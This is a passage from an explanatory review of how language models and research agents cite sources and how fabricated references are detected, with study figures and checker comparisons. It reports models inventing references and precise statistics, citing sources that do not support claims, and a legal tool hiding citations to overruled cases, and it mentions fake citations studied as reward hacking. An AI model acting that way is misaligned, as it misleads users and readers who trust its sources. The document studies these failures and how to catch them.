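Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.4 scored lower on support than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored much lower than Opus 4.5.

The support rates may be too low for all the models. A citation failed if the page contradicted the claim or did not mention it, or if the judge was unsure. The topic check used only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the fact check used the same text, it would have missed any support further down. The rule for pairing citations with earlier sentences could also have made valid citations fail.

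In a second experiment, Onweller's team varied the maximum number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while the other two measures stayed above 92 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, which is consistent with the decline of Llama 3.1 8B when it received too many passages. The scoring could also contribute, because the pairing rule will assign more claims to each source if more research leads a model to write longer passages between citations.

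Hirsch and colleagues looked for the step at which support is lost in three open-source systems. In each system, some agents search and summarise, and an orchestrator agent writes the final report. On 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit.

For agents that condensed one document at a time, between 0.9 and 14.9 percent of sampled outputs had an error, depending on the system. The figure was 62.0 percent when an AI-Q agent summarised all the documents from a search together.

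A system can have low citation recall because it mishandles its citations or because it invents facts. Most of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. In about 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors, the claim was in the notes it had received, but it dropped the citation, gave too few or relied on a note that had none. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original source. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, had a more serious problem. In 95 percent of its errors, the material it had read did not support the claim. It often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source.

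Hirsch's team then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator original excerpts instead of notes raised citation recall from 64.5 to 69.7 percent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Telling it not to use uncited information had almost the same effect on recall and raised precision to 91.0 percent. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so the gains of about five points could be due to chance.

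### Citing retracted papers

A source can make the claim a model cites it for and still be unreliable, for example because the journal has retracted it. The measures described above would count such a citation as correct.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), Yao, Gu and colleagues took 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion.

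| Chatbot | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

ChatGPT named a retracted paper without a warning in 28 answers, and Grok did so in 37. The retracted paper was the right answer to these questions, so the error was the missing warning. The test doesn't show how often chatbots rely on retracted papers to answer ordinary questions about stem cells.

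When the researchers asked DeepSeek about 20 papers that were still in good standing, it invented a reference every time, so it was not avoiding the retracted papers out of caution.

### Does search remove errors or only change their kind?

These results might suggest that search only replaces invented references with real ones that don't support the text. To test this properly, researchers would give a model the same requests with and without search, and check whether each reference exists, has the right details and supports the claim. None of these studies does all of this, but two come close.

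Wu's team tested GPT-4 both ways and scored links and support for claims, but not bibliographic details. Combining the team's figures gives these results per 100 links.

| Result | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Link does not work | 31 | 1 |
| Link works, but the page supports no claim in the answer | 30 | 4 |
| Link works, and the page supports at least one claim | 39 | 95 |

With search, the number of real but useless pages fell from 30 to 4, whereas it should have risen if search only relocated errors. The share of unsupported claims also fell, from 57.8 to 30.6 percent. The average number of unsupported claims per answer fell less, from 2.4 to 1.9, because GPT-4 made about six claims per answer with search and four without.

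OpenScholar's results support the same conclusion. Answering computer science questions from memory, GPT-4o invented 78.7 percent of the papers it cited, and its citation F1 was 0.1 percent. When it received retrieved passages, its F1 rose to 31.1 percent. F1 would have stayed near zero if retrieval had only replaced invented papers with real but unsupportive ones. The comparison somewhat favours retrieval, because the researchers judged papers cited from memory only by their abstracts, while many of the retrieved passages came from the full text. But this can't explain most of the difference, since nearly four fifths of the papers cited from memory were invented and had no abstract to check. In the full OpenScholar system, the small trained model cited no invented papers.

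The legal study gives weaker support. GPT-4, answering without search, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. But when the researchers counted only direct answers, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Much of their advantage came from answering fewer questions. The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it answer questions it should have declined.

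Retrieval can also make answers more accurate. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, GPT-4o answered 130 neurology questions four times each. Giving it relevant documents raised the share of correct answers from 60 to 87 percent and cut the share of wrong ones from 12 to 4 percent. The rest were inaccurate but not entirely wrong. This study did not score citations.

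Search therefore seems to reduce the total error rate and change which errors are most common. Invented references become rare, and missing or inadequate support becomes the main problem. It is less clear how much search improves bibliographic details. Rao and Callison-Burch found that only about half of references were fully correct with search, but they did not run their test without it.

How much search helps current models is also uncertain. The two closest comparisons used versions of GPT-4 and other models from 2023 and 2024, which invented a large share of their references when working from memory. Newer models invent fewer, so search has fewer inventions to prevent. The 2026 studies of deep research agents include no comparison without search. The agents' long reports can contain many unsupported claims even if search lowers the rate per claim.

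### Why readers may miss unsupported citations

Magesh and colleagues argue that a real case cited for the wrong rule is potentially more dangerous than an invented case because it is harder to spot. A lawyer who looks up an invented case will usually find nothing, but one who looks up *Robers* will find a Supreme Court decision with the right name and subject, and must read the ruling to discover that the answer is the opposite of what the court held.

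Quick checks do little to catch these errors. In Onweller's test, 93.7 percent of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7 percent led to a page that supported the claim. At least 46 of every 100 citations therefore led to a relevant page that did not support the claim, and someone who skimmed such a page would probably be reassured.

Patients may find checking a source even harder than lawyers do. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that people looking for health information may lack the time, language skills, background knowledge or access to databases that checking requires. Even if the source supports the claim, they have to judge whether it is good enough for their situation. A study of young adults, for example, may be of little use to an 80-year-old.

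Software that filters citations can make checking harder. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so readers had no link that would reveal the problem. Magesh's team suspects that the software writes the statement first and then withholds citations to cases marked as overruled.

The argument that readers miss unsupported citations more often than invented ones is plausible, but these studies did not measure how often readers catch either. Unlike an invented citation, an unsupported one leads to a real document, so a reader who opens the *Robers* decision can learn what the court held.

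## Detecting inventions without a database

A reader can sometimes detect an invented reference without opening any sources, but has to open a source to check whether it supports a claim. To detect an invention, the reader can ask the model more about the work, repeat the request, look for signs of invention in the reference's wording, or ask another model whether the reference is real. Unlike probes, these methods don't require access to a network's internal activity, so they work with any chatbot.

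### Questioning a model about its own reference

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from police interviews. Detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions because made-up details are less likely to agree. The researchers treated separate sessions with one model as separate witnesses.

In one study, six models each suggested five reference titles on each of 200 computer science topics. A title counted as invented if a Bing search for it in quotation marks found nothing. By this rule, GPT-4 invented 46.8 percent of its titles. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each agreed with the Bing result on at least 99.

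The team then tried two kinds of question on every title.

- A direct question asks whether the reference exists. The model answers ten times, and the score is the share of answers that say yes.
- An indirect question asks who wrote it, in three separate sessions. The model then estimates how much each pair of author lists overlaps, and the score is the average.

In their example, a model was asked directly whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, and it said yes. When asked who wrote the paper, it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. The two lists share no names, which suggests that the model was not recalling a record.

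For GPT-4, the simplest direct question had an AUC of 0.887 and the indirect one 0.878. Indirect questions worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining both kinds worked best for every model. Neither kind worked well on the smallest models. All six models are now several generations old.

A false title can pass the indirect test if it resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. A real title can also fail, because a model may remember a title without its authors.

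Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive". Running all of them on GPT-4's 1,000 titles cost about $74, or 7.4 cents per title. The Bing searches that supplied the correct answers cost 2.5 cents each.

A later study suggests that author questions would fail for most of the literature. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked who wrote them. They pooled the true and suggested names for each paper and measured what share were wrong or missing. This error rate was above 98 percent for rarely cited papers and below 37 percent for highly cited ones. They drew the sample from 1.92 million papers, which had a median of seven citations.

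These error rates are not false-alarm rates, because the indirect test scores agreement between answers, and a model can give the same wrong names three times. But a model with no stable memory of a paper's authors will often give different names each time, which makes a real paper look invented. Agrawal's test partly avoided this problem because each model answered questions about titles it had just suggested, which tend to belong to well-known works. An editor who asks a model about somebody else's reference list doesn't have that advantage.

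The sessions also need to be separate. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of longer conversations, found that models repeat incorrect references from their first answer in later ones. Agreement between answers in the same chat may therefore be no evidence that a reference is real.

Agreement is a weak signal when a model makes the same mistake consistently. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested three detectors, based on uncertainty or agreement, on a small Llama model's answers about scientists. Their AUC was between 0.53 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. A checker that could read the scientists' profiles reached 0.987. The paper chose a type of question that models get wrong even when they can answer separate questions about the underlying facts, so the same detectors may do better on references.

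### References that recur

A user can repeat the original request and see whether the reference comes back, instead of asking about the reference. Naser ran each of his prompts three times on ten models. Of the titles that a model gave in only one run, 28.6 percent matched a real publication closely enough to pass his strict threshold, compared with 88.9 percent of those it gave in at least two runs. The difference was even larger when models agreed with each other. Only 16.5 percent of titles from one model passed, compared with 87.4 percent of titles from two models and 95.6 percent of titles from three or more.

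Real works recur because a model that has learned a record well gives it a high probability in every run. Inventions come from a huge number of similar possibilities, each with a small probability. The table shows the calculation for three hypothetical titles, assuming independent runs.

| Title | Chance in each run | Appears at least once in three runs | Appears at least twice | Share of appearing titles that pass |
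|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous paper | 60% | 93.6% | 64.8% | 69% |
| Obscure real paper | 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 10% |
| One particular invention | 2% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 2% |

Keeping only titles that appear in at least two runs removes nearly all the inventions here, but it also removes nine in ten of the obscure real papers the model named.

Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in all 13 of their models. They scored repetition as one minus the ratio of different titles to total references, so 100 references with 60 different titles score 0.4. GPT-5's real references scored 0.51 and its invented ones 0.04. But DeepSeek's invented references scored 0.23, higher than the real ones from Microsoft's Phi-4, which scored 0.19. A cut-off that suits one model could therefore be wrong for another.

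Naser's percentages are probably too high for references written from memory. By the earlier reconstruction, about 44 percent of the references in his audit came from prompts that supplied a list of papers to choose from. Ten models choosing from one list will often agree, and nearly all their choices will be real. Naser doesn't mention excluding these references. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which seem to have taken most of their references from the lists, shared 54 percent of their combined titles, compared with 15 to 25 percent for most pairs of models. Similar training may explain some of that overlap, but the two Llama 4 models shared only 31 percent.

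His strict threshold also makes titles that only one model gave look less reliable than they are. About 60 percent of the references that failed it seem to cite real works with wrong or missing details. If the same is true of titles that only one model gave, roughly two thirds of those titles belong to real works. The share may be lower, since real works are more likely to recur, but a filter that requires agreement would still discard many references that a user could have corrected.

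The surviving references would mostly be ones that specialists already know. Even before filtering, the references Naser confirmed had a median citation count of 359 to about 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. Zhong and colleagues searched two large open collections of training text for titles together with their first authors. They found almost no mentions of papers with four citations or fewer, although small differences in punctuation can hide a match. A model is unlikely to recall such papers, especially more than once.

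Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a reference is real when the models learned from the same text. If many web pages repeat a false reference, several models can reproduce it.

Three runs cost three times as much as one, whether they use one model or three. Someone compiling a reading list can afford this, but the method doesn't help an editor, who has a finished list and can't repeat the request that produced it.

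### Clues in the wording

An editor could use a classifier that needs only the text of each reference. Naser trained one on 27 features, including the length of the title, the number of authors, the year and whether there is a DOI. The best version, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.876. When he trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the AUC averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

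No single feature distinguishes false references from real ones very well. The year is the most informative, because false references have slightly more recent dates, but its AUC was only 0.619. False references also list fewer authors (1.81 on average, versus 2.07 for real ones), and only 5 percent include "et al.", compared with 22 percent of real ones.

In older models, missing details were a stronger sign that a reference was invented. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented 62.4 percent of their incomplete references but 14.3 percent of their complete ones.

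Naser's test probably makes the classifier look better than it is. His matching score deducts points for a missing year or wrong authors, and the classifier also takes the year and authors as input. It can therefore partly predict the score without learning anything about whether the work exists.

He also split the references into training and test data at random, so a famous paper that several models cited can appear in both. A classifier given the exact length of every title can then learn to recognise particular papers. Holding out one model doesn't solve this, because the other nine cite many of the same works.

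The supplied lists may also have helped the classifier. If they shortened long author lists to "et al.", the classifier could use that to tell copied references from recalled ones. Testing it on new topics, with only references written from memory, would remove both problems.

### When only one reference in a hundred is false

Even if the AUC of 0.876 is accurate, the classifier would be a poor way to screen published papers. A detector with that AUC could plausibly catch 80 percent of false references while wrongly flagging 20 percent of real ones. If an editor ran such a detector on 10,000 references, of which 1 percent were false, it would catch 80 of the 100 false references but also flag 1,980 real ones.

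- Of the 100 false references, it flags 80.
- Of the 9,900 real ones, it flags 1,980.
- Precision is 80/2,060, or about 4 percent.

The classifier flags about 25 real references for every false one. To reach even 50 percent precision without missing more false references, it could flag at most 80 of the 9,900 real ones, or 0.8 percent.

Naser proposes the classifier as a first filter and estimates that it would cut database lookups by 40 to 60 percent. In the example, an editor who looked up only the flagged references would avoid 79 percent of the lookups but miss 20 of the 100 false references. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work a lookup takes. The classifier would be more useful for a list straight from a chatbot, where many more of the references may be false.

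### Asking a model for a verdict

The most convenient method is to ask a language model whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues tried this with the 13 models from their audit. They showed each model 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their study of conference papers, one at a time, and asked it to label each true or false. The average accuracy was 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56 percent by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. GPT-5 reached 36 percent.

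Accuracy this far below chance is suspicious. On average, the models accepted 30 percent of valid references and 54 percent of invalid ones, whereas a judge with no information would accept both at the same rate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 27 percent of the time, so reversing all its verdicts would have made it right 73 percent of the time.

The scoring may explain part of this. The prompt asked whether the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate, but the team's software had checked only titles. A reference that gave a real paper the wrong year could be valid in the answer key but false under the prompt. The invalid references included real papers with wrong titles. Some of these errors had spread through many reference lists, so they may have appeared in the models' training data. The team doesn't report how many answers were unusable. Counting those as wrong would lower accuracy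 on both valid and invalid references.

The result is also weak evidence about judges that search, because Xu's team turned on search through the same third-party setting that had barely changed most models' references in the main experiment, and the prompt didn't tell the models to use it. *CiteAudit* similarly reports that chatbots didn't reliably search even when explicitly told to, and that it was often unclear where their evidence came from.

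A judge that must label every reference true or false has no way to record a failed search. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi gave his judge a third option, "unverifiable", and a budget of three searches. The judge had to report how many searches it used, and could label a reference fabricated only with positive evidence. Naboulsi still found errors when he checked its labels by hand.

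### Newer judges

Newer models did much better in a test with clearer labels. For *CiteCheck*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) started with 982 real physics references. They left about a third unchanged, altered details in another third, and had GPT-4o-mini turn the rest into references to papers that don't exist. They defined the three classes in the prompt and tested each model on 792 of the references, with and without web search. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The F1 scores in the table are for fabricated references only.

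| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | F1 for fabricated references without search | F1 for fabricated references with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 73.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 81.6% | 82.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 78.7% | 63.9% | 90.0% |

Search helped all three models, and fabricated references were easier to identify than altered ones. Adding 27 worked examples to the prompt raised Claude's accuracy with search to 83.2 percent.

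This test was easier than Xu's. One small model wrote all the false references, and 85 percent of the original papers were on a preprint server, where a search can easily find them. Each reference also came with a link that a model could try to follow. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement is due to better models.

*CiteAudit* tested judges on two sets of references. The researchers made the false references in the first set by editing real ones, and 41 percent of that set was false. They collected the second set from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources, and 14 percent of it was false. Altered references counted as false in both sets. The last column of the table applies each model's error rates on the second set to a list in which 1 percent of references are false.

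| Model | Real references flagged, first set | Real references flagged, second set | Precision, second set | Precision at 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2% | 14.3% | 46.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 47.7% | 21.0% | 1.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro caught 75.2 percent of the false references in both sets and wrongly flagged about the same share of real references in each. Its precision still fell from 78.6 percent in the first set to 46.0 percent in the second, almost entirely because the second set had a lower base rate of false references.

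The results for the other two models are more puzzling. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set but nearly half of the 2,889 in the second. A strict judge may treat the abbreviations, missing fields and preprints that later appeared elsewhere in real manuscripts as errors, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's false alarms fell sharply on the same references. The *CiteAudit* paper describes the results on the two sets as strongly consistent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A good score on artificial errors doesn't show that a judge will work on real reference lists.

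Legal citations are a harder test because a checker may need to read the decision. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into excerpts from court briefs and added some statements that language models had written about cases. Of the 4,499 citations, 1,107 were false in some way. The errors included nonexistent cases, wrong page numbers, changed quotations and misdescribed rulings. GPT-5 checked the citations as an agent that could search legal databases and update its assessment after each step.

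The agent caught 84.4 percent of the errors, a recall 26.2 percent better than without the search tools, but its F1 was only 55.0 percent. If the recall and F1 figures both cover all the citations together, precision was about 41 percent, so about three in five flags were counted as wrong. Some of those flags may have been justified, because the agent also found several genuine errors in briefs lawyers filed before chatbots were common.

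The agent reliably caught nonexistent cases and names that didn't match the citation, but it caught only 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt. It sometimes failed because it couldn't get the page numbers or other records it needed, many of which are easy to find only in commercial databases.

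## Checking references against databases

Looking a reference up in a bibliographic database is usually more reliable than asking a model about it, because the database either holds a record of the paper or doesn't. But a search can fail even when the paper exists, because no database lists everything and software often misreads the reference it has to look up.

### From a reference list to a verdict

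Xu and colleagues built a program called CiteVerifier for their study of conference papers. It works in much the same way as other checkers:

1. Extract the reference list from the paper, usually a PDF, and split it into single references.
2. Parse each reference into fields with GROBID, a program made for this purpose.
3. Look for the title in a local store of references that the program has already checked.
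4. If it isn't there, search a copy of DBLP, the computer science index, and then Google Scholar.
5. If those searches fail, search the web.
6. If that fails too, have a language model parse the reference again, in case GROBID misread it, and repeat the searches.
7. Compare the title with the titles found. Pass the reference if the best match scores above the threshold, and flag it otherwise.
8. Have a person check the flagged references.

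The easiest lookups come first, because most references are real and an easy lookup can confirm many of them. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes a version that teachers can carry out by hand on student dissertations. The teacher looks for each work in an index and, if it is there, compares the authors, year, venue and page numbers with the record.

### Two ways to score a match

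CiteVerifier compares titles by their edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other:

title similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer title

A reference passes if this score is above 0.9, whatever its other fields contain. Xu's team checked the threshold against its own data, where only 0.4 percent of the references in real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3 percent of those written by models.

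The title part of Naser's 100-point score counts shared words instead of characters:

score = 60 × (words in both titles ÷ words in either title) + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

The table applies both rules to four references, using Naser's stricter threshold of 80 points.

- The correct reference is to a 2020 paper by Hendrycks and others, "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty".
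- A garbled version of the same reference gives the title as "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift".
- The reference with false authors is the one to a real article about Copilot that Denny and colleagues found, with three wrong authors and the wrong year.
- The invented reference comes from İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* It credits "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" to Schramowski, Turan and Andersen in 2022. Researchers with those surnames and two others did publish an article that year. Its title begins "Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases" and goes on to mention right and wrong.

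| Reference | Title similarity | Xu's rule | Naser's score | Naser's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | Pass | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 | Pass |
| Garbled title | 0.57 | Flag | 46 + 20 + 20 = 86 | Pass |
| False authors and year | 1.00 | Pass | 60 + 0 + 0 = 60 | Flag |
| Invented | Below 0.6 | Flag | 13 + 20 + 20 = 53 | Flag |

The garbled title is 33 edits away from the original, and the longer of the two has 77 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 33/77, or about 0.57. The titles share 10 of their 13 different words, which gives 46 of the 60 points. The total of 86 assumes full marks for authors, since the reference lists only Hendrycks "et al."

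The two rules give the same result for the correct and invented references but opposite results for both altered ones. Moving a phrase within a title changes many characters but few words, while false authors don't affect the result under Xu's rule. Under Naser's rule, the invented reference gets 40 of its 53 points from borrowed surnames and a matching year, so it would pass if its title shared two thirds of its words with a real title.

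### A test on 2.2 million references

Xu's team ran CiteVerifier on 2,199,409 references from AI and security conferences. Research assistants then searched by hand for each of the 2,530 references it flagged.

| Result of the manual search | References | Share of flags | Share of all references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,301 | 51.4% | 0.059% |
| Website, code or other non-academic source | 490 | 19.4% | 0.022% |
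| Real work with wrong details | 136 | 5.4% | 0.006% |
| Untraceable | 603 | 23.8% | 0.027% |

CiteVerifier wrongly flagged only about one in 1,700 references as missing when the work was a valid publication. These false alarms still made up half of the flags because invalid references were even rarer, at about one in 3,000.

The same program was far more precise on references that models had written. Of the 400 it flagged, 392 were false, a precision of 98 percent instead of 29. Its false-alarm rate was higher, at about 2 percent of the models' real references compared with 0.08 percent of the real references in conference papers. But half of the models' references were false, so correct flags greatly outnumbered false alarms.

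A filter probably also improved the conference figures. If 0.4 percent of all the conference references scored 0.9 or less, there would have been about 8,800 flags, roughly 6,000 more than the team counted. The team removed extraction errors before counting, which would explain the difference. Any invented references among those 6,000 are missing from the total of 739 invalid references.

The number of invalid references that CiteVerifier accepted is much harder to estimate. Reviewers checked 400 accepted references and found none that were invalid. But if 0.75 percent of all accepted references were invalid, a random sample of 400 would still contain none about one time in 20. The result is therefore compatible with anything from zero to about 16,000 missed references, which would be 22 times as many invalid references as the audit found.

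The team chose the sample size to give a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin is reasonable for a share near one half but too wide for one that is probably well below 1 percent. The reviewers would have needed to check about 8,900 accepted references, and find none invalid, to show with the same confidence that CiteVerifier caught at least half of the invalid references. The perfect score also suggests that they mainly checked whether each work existed. If even 1 percent of the accepted references had a wrong author or year, a sample of 400 would almost certainly have contained one.

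### Counting flags per paper

An editor can get more out of an imprecise checker by counting the references it flags in each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) applied the same 0.9 title rule to papers from language-processing conferences, then checked the flagged papers by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they found no corresponding work, or only a similar one that differed in at least two important details.

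| Flags in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed hallucinated reference | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

An editor who checked only papers with four or more flags would have 77 to check instead of 2,950, but would miss 236 of the 295 affected papers. Sakai's team argues that the pattern arises because parsing errors rarely occur several times in one paper, but this depends on the parser. In İlter's study, parsing errors produced an average of 28 false flags per paper.

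### When the parser causes the error

The first version of İlter's study, from January 2026, reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing work. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter repeated the audit and found a rate of 0.14 percent.

Most of the original errors came from reading PDFs. Text extracted from a PDF often loses its spaces, so the end of a DOI can run into the next word. İlter's software included the extra text in the DOI, and when that DOI failed to open, it counted the reference as a phantom. It also mistook fragments of tables for references. In 16 of the 50 papers, it found no references.

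For the second version, İlter read the references from the files used to typeset the papers. Of the 939 references that the original software had flagged as phantoms, 731 matched a reference in those files, and none of the 939 was fabricated. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first version had extracted nothing.

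Li and colleagues isolated the effect of parsing more cleanly by running Hallucinator, an open checker, on the same references in two formats. When the fields were already separated in BibTeX files, it flagged 3.0 percent of the real references. When it had to extract the fields from PDFs, it lost about a third of all the references and flagged 17.1 percent of the real ones it could read.

Better parsers reduce these errors but don't remove them. In tests of the parser for CiteTracer, Li's own checker, adding a language model raised the accuracy of author fields from 85.6 to 98.2 percent. Showing the model an image of each reference as well raised the accuracy of identifiers from 93.1 to 96.5 percent. That still leaves 3.5 percent of identifiers wrong, many times the rate of invented references in most published papers. Journals could avoid much of the problem by asking authors for their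 reference files along with the PDF.

### Real works that searches miss

Even a perfectly parsed reference can be missing from an index. İlter's software could not settle 326 references, and he judged each one with help from an AI assistant.

| Verdict | References |
|---|---|
| Real, as cited or under a later title | 189 |
| Blog post, report, thesis or similar source | 79 |
| Real, but missing from the indexes searched | 19 |
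| Real, but damaged during extraction | 18 |
| Fabricated | 13 |
| Real work with an altered title or author | 4 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

Zhao and colleagues similarly found that non-academic sources and badly parsed titles were the most common reasons for wrongly unmatched references. Book chapters can also go unmatched, because an index may list only the whole book. A match may also fail when a reference translates a foreign title into English and the index has only the original.

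New papers are hard to check because their records change, and the newest may not be in any index yet. A preprint may get a new title when a journal publishes it, and an index may keep only one version. İlter therefore compared each preprint reference with both the paper's first title and its latest.

Incomplete coverage is a particular problem in law. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash falsely flagged 65.9 percent of the citations missing from CourtListener, a free collection of court decisions. The model treated a case's absence from the collection as evidence that the case didn't exist.

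Searching more databases helps only if the checker combines the results sensibly. Suppose each of three indexes lacks 5 percent of real papers, and the gaps are independent. A checker that flags a reference when any index lacks it will flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, of real papers. One that flags a reference only when all three lack it will flag 0.05³, or one in 8,000. In practice, the same obscure works tend to be missing from every index, so the benefit is smaller.

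The stricter approach wrongly flagged many real references when Kim and colleagues let language models look references up. With up to five lookups per reference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 43.1 percent of real references, compared with 12.7 percent when it relied on memory. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. Kim's team recommends flagging a reference only when several sources lack the work or a record contradicts the reference, and having a person check other doubtful cases.

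A search can also return nothing because the server is overloaded or refuses automated requests. İlter's revised audit counts such references separately as "not checked", and the link checker urlhealth similarly labels some addresses unknown.

The best evidence that a work doesn't exist is often its absence from the journal or proceedings that supposedly published it. For example, Xu's team went through the complete proceedings of the 2021 conference that was supposed to contain the "Heimdallr" paper. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe how journalists at *Nature* checked suspicious references in a similar way, by trying the link or DOI, then searching the web, then looking in the journal's archive. Checking the archive works for journals whose archives are complete, but there is no equivalent list of all theses or technical reports.

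### Inventions that pass

A checker that compares only titles will accept a real title with false authors. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much checking author names can help. It tests the AtomGPT reference checker on the 100 false references that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers. AtomGPT's checker gives up to 60 points for the title, 25 for the authors and 15 for the journal. It labels a reference verified at 80 points or more, partial at 60 to 79, and likely hallucinated below 60.

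| Label | References | Average title match | Average author match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely hallucinated | 66 | 46% | 4% |
| Partial | 28 | 94% | 8% |
| Verified | 6 | 99% | 60% |

The 28 partial references had titles very close to real ones but almost entirely different authors, so a rule based on titles would probably have passed many of them. The weights still favour titles heavily. A reference with an exact real title gets at least 60 points, so the checker can never label it "likely hallucinated", even if every other field is false. When a reference has no authors or journal, the checker uses the title score for the missing field, so a matching title counts for even more.

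The published detection rate of 94 percent counts both partial and likely hallucinated references as caught. It may be slightly too high, because an overloaded server can return no results, which gives a reference zero points. Every reference in the test set was false, so this failure looks like a correct detection, and the test can't measure how often the checker wrongly flags real references.

Comparing authors doesn't help if the checker can't find the right record. Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated references blended details of real works, but an automatic author comparison flagged only two of the nine. For five others, the altered title was too different for the search to find the original. Before manual review, İlter's list of likely fabrications contained 49 references. Only five of them were among the 13 fabricated ones, a precision of 10 percent and a recall of 38 percent.

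İlter's count of 13 could also be too low. The software accepted 8,645 references because their identifiers or titles matched, and it compared authors only for references that had failed those checks. A reference with a real title and entirely invented authors would have passed without anyone looking at it.

Checking identifiers can pass invented references and flag real ones. One of the fabricated references gave the correct preprint number for a paper called Self-Refine but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A reader who followed the number would find a real and very similar paper. In İlter's audit, 41 real works had identifiers that didn't open or belonged to something else. The workflow in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* immediately flags a reference if its DOI fails to open, which would catch many honest mistakes along with the inventions. Kim's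 team tested a checker that looked only at DOIs, and it caught 21.8 percent of false references. Fewer than half of the real references in that test had a DOI.

An invented work can acquire a database entry. The 2018 article on hardware tampering that Xu's team couldn't trace appears in Google Scholar, but only as a record of other papers citing it. The garbled AugMix title appeared in 16 of the conference papers and has 220 citations in Google Scholar. Xu's team suspects that it spread from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, whose citation button supplied the wrong title. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors can pick up false references from Google Scholar and reference managers without using a language model.

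A checker that accepts any matching entry will pass these references with a perfect title score. If it also stores accepted references, as CiteVerifier does, it can keep accepting the same error in other papers. Requiring a record to lead to the work, or at least to a publisher's page, would prevent this but also reject some real works that are not online.

### How accurate are the available tools?

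Most published accuracy figures come from people who built one of the tools. An exception is a small comparison by Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. They ran five open checkers on 104 references from three documents. Their manual check found problems in 33 of the references, such as a wrong DOI, mismatched authors or no traceable source. The last column of the table applies each tool's error rates to a list in which 1 percent of references are false.

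| Tool | Recall | Real references flagged | Precision | Precision at 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% | 1.9% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% | 1.9% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% | 2.2% |
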